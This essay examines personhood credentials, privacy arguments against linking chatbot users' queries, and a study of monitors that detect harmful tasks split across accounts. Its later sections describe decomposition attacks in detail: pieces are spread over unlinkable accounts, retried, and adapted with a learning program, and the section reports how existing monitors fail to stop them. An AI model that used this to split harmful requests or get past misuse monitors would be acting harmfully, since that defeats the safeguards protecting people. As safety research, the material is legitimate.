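The largest attempt to give each person one credential is World ID, from a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. People enrol at a device called the Orb. According to the company's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code, and checks that the person has not enrolled before. It then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that about 17.9 million people had signed up, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. Even if all of them used the same AI service, they would make up less than a fifth of its users if it had 100 million.

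The basic mechanism is the scoped pseudonym. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*, a guide for software developers, explains that a person always produces the same pseudonym for the same action and different pseudonyms for different actions. If a service defines "open an account" as one action, a second attempt by the same person produces a pseudonym the service has already recorded.

The code in World ID's *world-id-primitives* includes a newer, reusable session identifier that lets a service check that the same World ID is still interacting with it. According to the code's comments, the value produced in a session proof does not show uniqueness. To support the thirty-request memory, a provider would therefore have to use the uniqueness check at sign-up and the session identifier afterwards.

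The uses World promotes have little to do with AI providers. Axios mentions a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified humans and a test of the Orb for checking employees. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes integrations with video calls and document signing.

### The European wallet

The European Union is instead using government documents. Kennedys' *The European Digital Identity Framework* explains that every member state must offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds a person's official identity data, by the end of 2026. Each country must ensure that the data set is unique to one person there. With the wallet, people would not need an iris scan, and a provider would not need to trust a private company's hardware.

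The EU's digital identity wallet is behind schedule. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet by early 2026 and that the specification was unfinished.

The wallet also fails to meet the second requirement for a personhood credential. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) explains that services can recognise a credential they have seen before and match their records. Issuing many single-use copies prevents this, but an issuer that cooperates with a service can still recognise the copies it made. Slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany make the same criticism and propose zero-knowledge credentials instead. Services must also register before they can request data directly from the wallet.

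Porcelli proposes that a single registered issuer check the wallet and hand out a limited number of blind-signed tokens, which other sites could accept without registering. The EU's age-verification system offers a precedent, since sites that only check proofs of age don't have to register. Under Porcelli's scheme, each person could appear at a site as at most k visitors per period, but only if the wallet restricted people to one pseudonym at the issuer, which it doesn't yet do. Because the tokens carry no pseudonym, a monitor still couldn't use them to group one person's visits. Porcelli considers the ideal to be a proof of possession with one pseudonym per site, but writes that none of its parts is ready for use.

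Politics may also hinder anonymous credentials. After a vote on the wallet's rules on 18 June 2026, the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works reported in *EU Digital Identity* that it had won protections against services asking for too much data, but lost on tracking protections and the right to use pseudonyms. Its director, Thomas Lohninger, had already complained in *EUDI Wallet*, on the German site netzpolitik.org, that a back door would let police trace any pseudonym to a real person.

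### Sold and lost credentials

A person can pass the check and then hand the account to someone else. Porcelli notes that participants rented out their keys in Idena, an early system that had people solve tests at the same time. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever people can lend credentials secretly.

Adler and colleagues argue that limiting each person to one credential makes credentials scarce, and that anyone who sells theirs gives up something they need. The second argument is weaker for a single AI provider, because someone who never uses chatbots loses nothing by signing up for one and selling the login. Scoped pseudonyms also protect the seller, since a ban from the chatbot can't follow them to a bank or a forum. Adler and colleagues also suggest short expiry dates and regular checks that the holder is still the same person. These help more, because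 the buyer has to go back to the seller each time, but they also inconvenience honest users.

Banned users can exploit the replacement of lost credentials. If the swindler tells the issuer that he lost his phone and receives a credential with a new secret, his pseudonym at service A changes and the ban no longer applies. To know which credential to cancel, the issuer must store more about its holders than the privacy requirement would ideally allow. Adler and colleagues mention back-up codes and short validity periods as compromises, and accept that recovery may sometimes fail.

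World ID 4.0 seems to handle this better. Users can replace their keys and recover their accounts, and the protocol calculates the session identifier from the account's number in World's register instead of from a particular key, so a new key should leave the identifier unchanged. Anyone could guess an account number by trying them all, so the calculation also includes a random-looking value that the user's software obtains from a separate group of servers.

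### Who gets to issue credentials

An issuer that decides who counts as a person has a lot of power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, or create as many false ones as it liked. False credentials are a particular problem for AI providers, since the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign was, according to Anthropic, working for a state. A provider would have to decide which governments' credentials to accept, and every refusal would affect ordinary citizens of that country.

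Biometric issuers can enrol people who lack official identity documents, a group that Adler and colleagues, citing an estimate, put at about 850 million. But irises can't be changed after a leak, and INSS's *The Orb's Eye*, from the US National Defense University, warns of surveillance, coercion and the covert acquisition of World IDs from people who don't realise what they are giving away. World's design limits what services learn, but this gives little protection if an Orb is compromised. Several governments have restricted the project over its data collection, and some have since lifted the restrictions.

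Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that people can choose between an iris scan, a government document and perhaps a network of acquaintances. They accept that one person could then hold several credentials, and call the result "bounded". The bound matters a great deal for a monitor that tracks each account's history. Sixty suspicious requests spread evenly over three accounts still leave twenty in each, which is plenty of evidence, but the swindler's four requests would leave only two in one account and one in each of the others.

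A combination of issuers is safer when few people can get credentials from more than one of them. Two regions that each serve only their own residents meet this condition, but many people could get credentials from both an iris scanner and a passport office. Issuers that rely on the same document could also check privately whether someone has already used that document with another issuer.

### How far a ban can follow someone

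Within one service, a ban can follow a person even if the service doesn't know their name, as the example of 8C41 shows. But mistaken bans would also last longer, because people could no longer get around them by opening another account, as they often can now. They could at least appeal anonymously, by presenting the credential again to prove that 8C41 is theirs.

The ban applies only at the service that imposed it, which is intended but also a weakness. If the swindler sends half of his requests to each of two AI companies, they can't discover this by comparing pseudonyms. Companies that knew their users' names could compare those, if the law allowed it. Providers could instead agree to act as a single service, so that N = PRF(secret, "AI providers", year) is the same at all of them. They would then recognise the swindler everywhere, but they would also recognise every other customer they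 share. PACT offers a milder version, in which sites share a hidden counter and misconduct at one reduces a person's access at all of them. That would spread the consequences of a ban without letting any site read a person's history elsewhere.

If a subscriber pays for 8C41 by card, though, the provider has the name on the card, and whether the account stays anonymous depends on what the provider does with its billing records.

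## The case against linking users' queries

Service A knows one customer only as 8C41, but it has a file of every question he asked it that year. Opponents of linking think a provider shouldn't assemble such a file at all, whether it is tied to a name, a pseudonym or a device fingerprint.

Civil liberties groups have written a good deal about police access to chats but very little about monitors that look for split tasks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asks AI companies to hold less data and resist broad government demands, but its statements on chatbots don't cover what a provider should do about the man with the rent letters. Four arguments connect that position to a case against linking, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

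### Thinking in private

In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the law professor Neil Richards argues that surveillance is especially harmful when people are thinking, reading and talking things over to make up their minds. People who know they are being watched may not try out new or controversial ideas. Richards calls freedom from this kind of watching intellectual privacy.

Questions to a chatbot are often thoughts at an early stage. EFF (2025) gives examples such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship", and compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary. In *The state can read your mind*, the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones argues that people now do some of their reasoning on their phones and through the machines they talk to, so some records of that reasoning deserve the same protection as thoughts.

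Linking queries exposes more of a user's private life. Suppose a woman asks about abortion pills on Monday, bus times to the next state on Thursday, and a week later how much notice her employer needs for sick leave. Anyone might ask one of these questions, but together they show that she is planning to travel for an abortion. A monitor that could infer the swindler's scheme from his four requests could infer her plan too.

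The argument from intellectual privacy is weaker for requests that don't express a user's thinking. An agent that tests stolen passwords on a company's network is doing something for its user, and the reasons for protecting a reader don't obviously extend to that. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards, also criticises intellectual privacy itself as too narrow and politically fraught, and recommends limiting any technology that makes broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible. By that standard, a monitor that compares everybody's requests is objectionable whatever the requests are about.

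### Anonymous speech and inquiry

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried no name except "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 under a law against unsigned campaign literature. The US Supreme Court overturned the fine in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that people may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as fear of retaliation or a wish for privacy. He reasoned that Ohio could punish fraud directly and did not need to ban all anonymous leaflets to prevent it.

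Opponents of identity checks can similarly argue that the state can prosecute a swindler for fraud without making every letting agent show a passport to use AI. But McIntyre was addressing her neighbours, whereas a chatbot user is asking for help. The First Amendment also restrains governments, not companies, so a provider that chooses to check passports doesn't violate it. The case would matter much more if a US law required such checks for chatbots.

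Anonymous critics of the government still have reason to worry about what companies know about them. In September 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security used a customs law about merchandise to send Meta two subpoenas for the identities behind Facebook and Instagram accounts that warned Pennsylvanians about immigration agents, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord*. Meta told the account holders 22 days later. IBTimes UK describes a pattern of the department withdrawing demands when they are contested, before a court can decide whether they were lawful.

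### Records attract demands

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, sums up the history of user data as "if you keep it, they will come". In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) points to the precedent of Google, which stored the movements of hundreds of millions of phones for its own purposes. Police discovered they could ask the company who had been near a crime scene. Google received its first such "geofence warrant" in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to Justice Elena Kagan in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In July 2025 Google moved the data onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

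With a reverse prompt warrant, police would ask an AI company to identify everyone who had entered a particular question. To answer well, the company would have to search old requests by meaning, since people word the same question differently. The monitors that Brown and colleagues (2026) and Sun and colleagues built already group requests by subject or purpose, so a company that runs one has already done much of the work of that search. If it has also linked accounts, it can sort the results by person.

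In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Theodore Christakis describes how chats can leave a provider's control through a referral to the police, a government demand, a lawsuit or a data breach. He finds that the features that make a chatbot useful, such as memory and connected tools, also make its records easier to search and obtain. Memory kept for safety has the same drawback.

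### Suspicion before surveillance

To get an ordinary search warrant, the police show a judge why they suspect someone and describe what they want to search. A reverse warrant searches everyone's records to find a suspect. Pfefferkorn gives the example of police asking Google for everyone who looked up the address of a house that burned down. The list may include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier.

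Watching content across all accounts also starts by examining everybody, as does linking accounts by device, because the program has to compare every account before it can identify the relevant ones. On this view, an investigator should need a reason to suspect somebody before reading that person's questions. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, takes this position in JCCF (2026), which argues for narrow, warrant-based safeguards and against widening state access to AI chats.

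The Fourth Amendment, which requires warrants in the US, restrains the government and not a company that reads messages its own customers have sent it. That distinction matters less once the company starts passing what it finds to the government. Email companies have scanned for spam for decades without warrants, but a spam filter protects the person whose mail it reads, while a misuse monitor treats that person as a possible offender.

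### Do people hold back?

All four arguments become stronger if surveillance changes what people dare to ask. The best-known evidence concerns the events of June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examines monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the topics from keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

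He used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend before an event and another after it:

Views = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·A + β₃·s + error

Here t is the month, A is 0 before June 2013 and 1 afterwards, and s counts the months since June 2013. β₂ measures the sudden change in views, and β₃ measures the change in their trend. Both estimates were negative. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before the revelations, fell to about 2.2 million within two months, and did not return to their earlier growth.

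The timing isn't conclusive, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to these articles, and some of the drop may have been a return to normal. Penney did not find the same break in other groups of articles, which makes a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out fading interest in terrorism.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* uses Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. The researchers had people rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be if others knew they had searched for it. After June 2013, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble fell by a few points on Google's 100-point index. Outside the US, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. The effect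 was modest, but it is harder to attribute to a single news event because the terms covered so many subjects.

Chatbot users seem to behave differently, at least so far. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than email or social media posts, and respondents doubted that their chats would stay private. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT anyway, and more than a third their finances. Convenience may outweigh the worry, or the people who worry most may have already stopped asking certain things, which a survey of current users can't easily show. Nobody appears to have repeated Penney's test on chatbots, for instance by counting sensitive questions before and after news of a warrant.

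Surveillance can also do harm without chilling anyone's behavior. Richards is concerned about the power it gives watchers, who can use what they learn to coerce people or prosecute them selectively. A person is equally exposed to this whether or not she knows that a provider has linked her accounts.

### Who has asked for the chats

Private litigants have obtained far more conversations than the police are known to have. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. EFF objected that the court had relied on an unsupported claim that people who delete their chats are probably hiding infringement.

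The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats deleted from 26 September onwards. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

The plaintiffs also wanted to read the chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million and rejected its offer to search for the relevant ones instead. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and dismissed the privacy objection. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*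 (2026) reports that Wang added 88 million more in March 2026. Almost all of the 108 million conversations belong to people with no part in the case.

OpenAI used a process meant to remove or mask identifying details and restricted the plaintiffs' access, although a prompt can identify its author without containing a name. The company calls the Times's demand an invasion of its users' privacy. But MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that when a user sued OpenAI over privacy, the company argued that she had agreed to terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties".

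Government demands are fewer and narrower. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data became public in October 2025. The administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had repeated some of his prompts and its answers. Investigators didn't know his name, so they asked OpenAI for the account that had entered those prompts, and OpenAI sent a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited, since two long and specific answers were very unlikely to match anyone else's. But it showed that OpenAI could find an account from the words of a conversation. She adds that OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half.

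The FBI obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok from xAI under a warrant. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the records of a man accused of securities fraud, and another had already ruled that a defendant's chats with Claude were not privileged (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*). The Washington Post counted at least 12 criminal and civil cases in two years that used chatbot logs (Racovsky, 2026, *ChatGPT como testigo*). But a New York court refused to make OpenAI hand over a litigant's history because the prompts formed part of his legal strategy (Dippenaar, 2026, *Your ChatGPT prompts could become evidence one day*).

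Every publicly known warrant so far has concerned a single suspect. Opponents of linking predict that reverse prompt warrants will come and sweep in many users, and the Google precedent makes this plausible.

US law on police access to chatbot conversations is unsettled. In Chatrie, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's location history from Google, and it rejected the argument that users give up their privacy by letting Google store the data. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Suarez and Mieczkowski think the reasoning helps chatbot users but that the ruling covers only location data, so lawyers will also need to rely on an older appeals court ruling that protects the content of emails. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Stored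 Communications Act, a 1986 law on electronic messages, already requires a warrant for prompts and answers.

That argument suffered a setback on 3 December 2026 in lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, except for passages on weapons and explosives, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She didn't rule out that it could, but if other courts agree with her, users will depend more on the Constitution and company policy for privacy.

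### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

The EU's GDPR imposes duties that address some of these concerns. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the organisation to the data those purposes require, and a related principle limits how long it may keep the data.

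Suppose a provider stores the swindler's letter so that he can reopen the conversation next week. Searching the letter for signs of fraud is a separate purpose and needs a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on users. The provider can announce this purpose in its privacy policy from the start. If it decides only later to search old chats, it has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what users would have expected and how sensitive the data are. Using the linked file for advertising would need a fresh justification.

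A regulator applying the principle of data minimisation could reasonably ask why a provider keeps everything for 30 days if a monitor needs only thirty requests per user. But those thirty are the requests that look worst, and they could harm the user more in a divorce or a prosecution than all the rest combined.

The GDPR also has stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing such data, so the provider needs a further exception, such as explicit consent. A monitor that reads all chats can't avoid this data, and it's uncertain how far the exceptions cover misuse detection.

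In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's communications, partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. In 2024, in a case Max Schrems brought against Meta, the court ruled that data minimisation forbids a platform from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. Stopping a cyberattack is a better reason to read someone's messages than targeting ads, so the court might well allow a misuse monitor even though it rejected Meta's practice. A short rolling window of requests would be much easier to defend than a permanent file on each person.

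### What opponents would do instead

Most proposals from opponents of linking try to limit how much user data is stored for anyone to demand. The simplest is for the provider to delete each conversation once it has answered. Some business customers can already get this, though both big providers now want automated checks over time for their strongest models. Deletion protects past conversations better than future ones, since a court can order a company to start keeping what it used to delete, as Judge Wang did.

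A model that runs on the user's own laptop or phone sends nothing to a provider. The largest models don't fit on such machines, so users give up some capability. They also have to look after the records themselves. TechSpot describes a student accused of damaging 17 cars who agreed to let police search his phone, where they found his ChatGPT messages.

Confidential computing tries to offer large models with similar privacy by running them in a protected part of the server's hardware that the operator can't look into.

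1. It asks the server's chip for a signed description of the software that is running in the protected area.
2. It checks the signature against the chip maker's key, and the description against a published list of approved software.
3. It encrypts the question with a key that only the protected area can use.
4. The model answers inside that area, and the device decrypts the reply.

On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that applies this principle to conversations with its assistant. Christakis, who had proposed such a "Sealed Mode" in the first part of his study, calls it the first mass-market example of confidentiality by design instead of by promise. Users still have to trust the chip maker and whoever approves the software.

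Opponents of linking would have investigators get a court order for a named account. EFF asks AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, to warn users before complying with a demand so that the users can contest it, and to publish how many demands they receive. Relying on court orders is hard to combine with deleting users' data, because a warrant for a swindler's account is of little use if the provider has kept nothing.

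| Design | What a court order to the provider can reach | What the provider can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after each answer | Account details, and chats from the date of the order | Misuse visible within one session |
| Model on the user's device | Nothing | Nothing |
| Confidential computing | Account details and perhaps times of use | Only what software inside the protected area reports |
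| Storage, with access by targeted order | Stored chats of the named account | Misuse across sessions, if the provider looks for it |

### The tasks nobody sees

Supporters of monitoring reply that these designs can't detect tasks split across sessions. A monitor inside the protected hardware could still refuse an alarming request, but to compare sessions it would need a record of earlier ones, and opponents object to that record wherever it is stored. Christakis accepts that a provider can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation.

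Much of this reply's force comes from the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's conversations several times in June 2025. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, stress that the company banned the account but never contacted the police, and they want Canada to regulate chatbots under a new law on online harms. A sealed service would have produced no flags. The shooter also opened a second account after the ban, which a provider that recognised returning users might have caught.

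Opponents can answer that OpenAI found the first account without linking it to any other, and that the failure came later, when staff decided how to respond to the warning. The chats were alarming by themselves, so the case supports monitoring within an account more than searching for tasks split across accounts, though it does support recognising banned users who return. JCCF warns that the political response could make it normal for the government to see private AI conversations without proper judicial oversight.

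Crimes planned through split tasks still leave evidence elsewhere. A swindler posing as a landlord has to receive the rent. His tenants will hear from their real landlord, the bank can trace the payments, and the police can then get a warrant for a man they already suspect. Societies have long accepted that some criminals will plan by post or telephone without being monitored, and have relied on catching them in other ways.

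Relying on evidence from elsewhere works well for rent fraud, where losses are limited and courts can order repayment. It works much less well for an attack on a hospital network, and worse still for a biological weapon, where that evidence may be people who have already been harmed. Opponents of linking also can't assume that a serious attacker would use a private model instead. In the 2026 experiment by Brown and colleagues, the planning model made no progress without a stronger one, which in practice is often one that a provider hosts and could monitor.

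## Can content alone show whose answers are being combined?

The company that hosts a strong model receives every piece of a split task, whichever accounts the pieces come from. It doesn't receive the finished result, because the attacker combines the answers on their own computer. People who want to monitor content across all accounts hope that the requests alone will reveal that the answers are being combined. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits of this approach. Bowen Sun, the first author, also led the work on TwinGate, the monitor that groups requests by purpose, which the paper tests.

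### Linked requests and pooled answers

A provider can connect some requests, for example because they came through the same login. Sun and colleagues call such a set a linkable group. They call a person or gang that can collect answers in one place an access coalition. The rent swindler with four accounts is one access coalition with four linkable groups, while a reseller's relay is one linkable group containing a dozen coalitions. The provider can observe the linkable groups but not the coalitions. The harm depends on the coalitions, because a split task succeeds when one of them holds the answers to every piece.

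The hard cases are innocent people who ask for the same information as someone carrying out a scheme. A pensioner who typed the wrong account number may ask how long her bank has to recall a payment, and a swindler may ask the same thing. Her question is a matched ordinary request (the paper's term is "matched control"), meaning that it asks for something a harmful task needs, but nobody will combine the answer with the other pieces. A request for a soup recipe is also innocent, but a monitor can easily tell it apart from a piece of the scheme.

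To find the limits of what content can achieve, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal monitor. It has unlimited computing power, every request from every account, correct information about which requests the provider can link, and a perfect record of which piece of which task each request would supply. It lacks only information about who will combine the answers. No real monitor that works from the same traffic can beat it, because the ideal monitor could ignore its extra information and make the same decisions as the real one. Any limit on the ideal monitor therefore applies to real ones as well.

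### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose three accounts that the provider can't link each send one request on the same afternoon. One asks for a letter telling tenants about new bank details, another asks for a program that fills in names from a spreadsheet, and the third asks how long a bank has to recall a payment. In one case, the swindler controls all three accounts and has what he needs by evening. In the other, the requests come from a letting agent, a school secretary and the pensioner, who have never met. The wording, times and account details are the same in both cases.

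When the monitor decides about the letter, it has received the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision in both. Its records are therefore still identical when the request for the program arrives, and again when the banking question does, so those decisions match too. This means the monitor cannot refuse the swindler without also refusing one of the strangers. If it makes some of its decisions at random, the probabilities are the same in both worlds. More computing power makes no difference, because the monitor would still have the same information in both.

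Reading the model's draft answers before releasing them doesn't help either, nor does measuring activity inside the model. The provider derives the drafts and the measurements from the requests, so they too are the same in both worlds. Filtering the answers might make a piece less useful, but it can't show who is collecting the pieces.

This argument shows that traffic alone can't settle which world the provider is in, but not that the two worlds are equally likely. If three accounts ask within an hour for three parts of the same obscure piece of malware, they are unlikely to belong to three unconnected strangers. The strength of such evidence depends heavily on how often innocent people ask for the same things as attackers.

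### How many innocent requests a provider must refuse

Sun and colleagues calculate how many innocent people a provider must turn away to stop an attacker in the hardest case, where nothing it can observe separates his request from the matched ones. Suppose that, besides the swindler, 300 people ask for the spreadsheet program, 90 for the translation, 40 for the letter and 25 for the answer about recalled payments. The provider can stop him by refusing any one of his four requests, and refusing the question about recalled payments turns away the fewest innocent people. Since the monitor can't tell his question from the other 25, it has to refuse all 26 to be sure of stopping him. If it refuses them half the time, it stops him half the time and turns away 12.5 innocent people on average.

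The general limit follows in four steps.

1. Let c be the number of matched ordinary requests for one piece. If the monitor refuses the attacker's request with probability p, it refuses each of the others with the same probability, so it refuses c·p innocent requests on average.
2. Let d be the smallest c among the pieces of a task. However the monitor spreads its refusals over the pieces, stopping the task with probability r costs at least d·r innocent requests.
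3. Let D be the sum of d over all tasks, and B the number of ordinary requests that the provider is willing to refuse. To keep the success rate of every task at or below q, the provider has to stop each one with probability at least 1 − q, so B must be at least D·(1 − q).
4. Solving for q gives the lowest success rate that the provider can guarantee:

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

This is the worst-task rate, meaning the rate for the task the monitor stops least often. A provider can reach the limit exactly by tossing one weighted coin in advance. Depending on the result, it either refuses the piece of each task that does the least harm to refuse, or refuses nothing.

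Sun and colleagues assembled 91 harmful tasks with 365 pieces and matched each piece with between 10 and 53 ordinary requests, for a total of 11,393. Taking the piece with the fewest matched requests in each task and adding up those requests gives D = 1,998, or about 22 per task. Stopping every task would mean refusing 1,998 of the 11,393 ordinary requests, or 17.54%. If the provider caps refusals at 1%, it can refuse about 114 ordinary requests, and the attacker's success rate is still about 94% (1 − 114/1,998). Refusing 10% would leave a success rate of 43%.

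If the provider doesn't need to stop every task, it can refuse fewer requests by starting with the tasks that need a piece few other people want. Refusing 2.23% of the matched requests this way stops a quarter of the tasks. The provider can also refuse fewer requests when several tasks share a piece, because one refusal disrupts all of them. When the researchers made 80% of the pieces shared, the percentage of matched requests the provider had to refuse to stop every task fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

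Protecting against misuse requires refusing more requests when the provider must decide as they arrive. On a smaller set of requests, a provider that could look back over the whole stream would have had to refuse 17.12%. A monitor with perfect information about the pieces, but no knowledge of future requests, refused 22.35%.

### When ordinary users come back

The 17.54% figure applies when every matched request comes from an account that is new to the provider. Many real users have a history with the provider. A letting agent, for example, may write to tenants every month from the same login. Suppose all the matched requests for a given piece come from one long-standing account, while the attacker uses a new account each time. The monitor can then choose one piece of each task and refuse the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. This stops every attacker who makes only one attempt,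 and it refuses one innocent request per task, or 91 in all, which is about 0.80% of the 11,393 requests.

The requests have the same content in both cases, and neither involves anyone's name. The burden shrinks because the provider can recognise honest users who return. It then shifts to newcomers, who are suspected only because they are new.

Real services presumably fall somewhere between the two extremes. Sun and colleagues tried random ways of dividing the matched requests among returning accounts and applied the same kind of rule, with a 1% cap on refusals. The attacker's median success rate was about 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. Sun and colleagues don't suggest that any of these groupings resembles a particular service. A provider would have to check its own logs to learn how many of the people who ask for sensitive pieces are returning customers.

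### What retries change

The attacker in these calculations gets one try at each piece. Now suppose that every request for a piece has a probability r of getting through, independently of earlier tries. An attacker who may try R times for each of n pieces obtains all of them with probability

[1 − (1 − r)ᴿ]ⁿ

If an attacker needs four pieces and each request gets through half the time, the attacker gets all four 6% of the time (0.5⁴) with one try per piece. With five tries per piece, the attacker gets any given piece 97% of the time and all four 88% of the time. With more tries, success approaches 100% unless the provider always refuses at least one piece, which means also refusing every innocent person who asks for it.

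A provider can avoid giving the attacker new chances by sticking to its decisions, so that once it has refused a piece it also refuses every rewording. But honest people rephrase their questions too, and the provider then refuses them several times over. Let β be the share of matched requests that the provider is willing to refuse, counting these repeats, and let d now be the share it would have to refuse to stop everything if each person tried once. The limit becomes

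lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d·[R − (R − 1)·β]))

With β at 1% and d at 17.54%, this gives the attacker a success rate of 94% with one try, as before, and 99% with five. Extra tries help the attacker much more in the case of the returning users, where d is 0.80%. There, a 1% cap lets the provider stop every attack when the attacker has one try, but the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two tries per piece and 92% with sixteen.

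These figures depend on counting refused requests. If the provider instead counts each innocent person once, and only when all their attempts fail, the limit doesn't depend on the number of tries. Sun and colleagues give both versions, but base their conclusion that retries remove the useful settings on the count of requests. A provider could reasonably prefer to count people, but it would still need a monitor that recognises every rewording of a refused request, which real monitors do imperfectly.

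Retrying also lets the attacker learn whether each request passed, while the provider doesn't learn whether a refusal stopped a swindler or a pensioner. In a simulation, Sun and colleagues gave a standard trial-and-error learning program only these yes-or-no results. It reached a success rate of 99.4%, compared with a median of 47.2% for an attacker who never adjusted.

### Tests of actual monitors

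The calculated limits describe the best conceivable monitor, so Sun and colleagues also measured what existing designs achieve. They invented 500 hacking-related programming tasks and ran them only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They kept a task if it met three conditions:

- Two commercial models refused it when asked for it outright.
- A smaller model, in a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, could not complete it alone.
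- The commercial service answered every piece separately, and the answers worked when put together.

This left 262 tasks. For 91 of them, the researchers could also produce at least ten matched ordinary requests for every piece. Language models wrote these by moving the original request into an innocent setting, and a program checked that the answers still did the same job.

The researchers added 1.5 million general requests, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They accepted a monitor's setting only if it refused at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of the general ones. They also rotated which of the requests for each piece counted as the attacker's, without changing the text or order, so a monitor couldn't do well just by recognising a particular wording.

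The study compared ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a provider could run, and one with exact information about which piece each request supplies. The table shows the main results for the 21 tasks reserved for evaluation, with one try per piece.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
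| Running summary of related requests, judged by a language model | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Comparison with a list of known pieces | 93.88% | 1.42% (over the limit) |
| Exact information, one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.34% (over the limit) |
| Exact information, a separate record for each account | 100% | 0% |

The best acceptable result, an attack success rate of 97.64%, is barely better than no defence. Three monitors reduced attack success to about 94%, but each refused slightly too many matched requests. TwinGate blocked nothing at any acceptable setting, and at settings that met only the limit on matched requests, it refused between 43% and 63% of general traffic. The policy with exact information shows why better recognition doesn't solve the problem. If it keeps one record for everybody, it combines requests from unrelated users and refuses more than a fifth of the matched requests.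 If it keeps a separate record for each account, it refuses no innocent requests but misses an attacker who uses a new account for each piece.

The researchers then tested the monitors on tasks from 11 families not used in training. With the largest number of matched requests, every acceptable monitor let through at least 99% of attacks on the first try and all of them on the second. The researchers also ran an easier version of the main test to check that the benchmark could register a successful defence. In that version, one monitor stopped every attack on the first try, but after a single retry, attack success against it averaged 99%.

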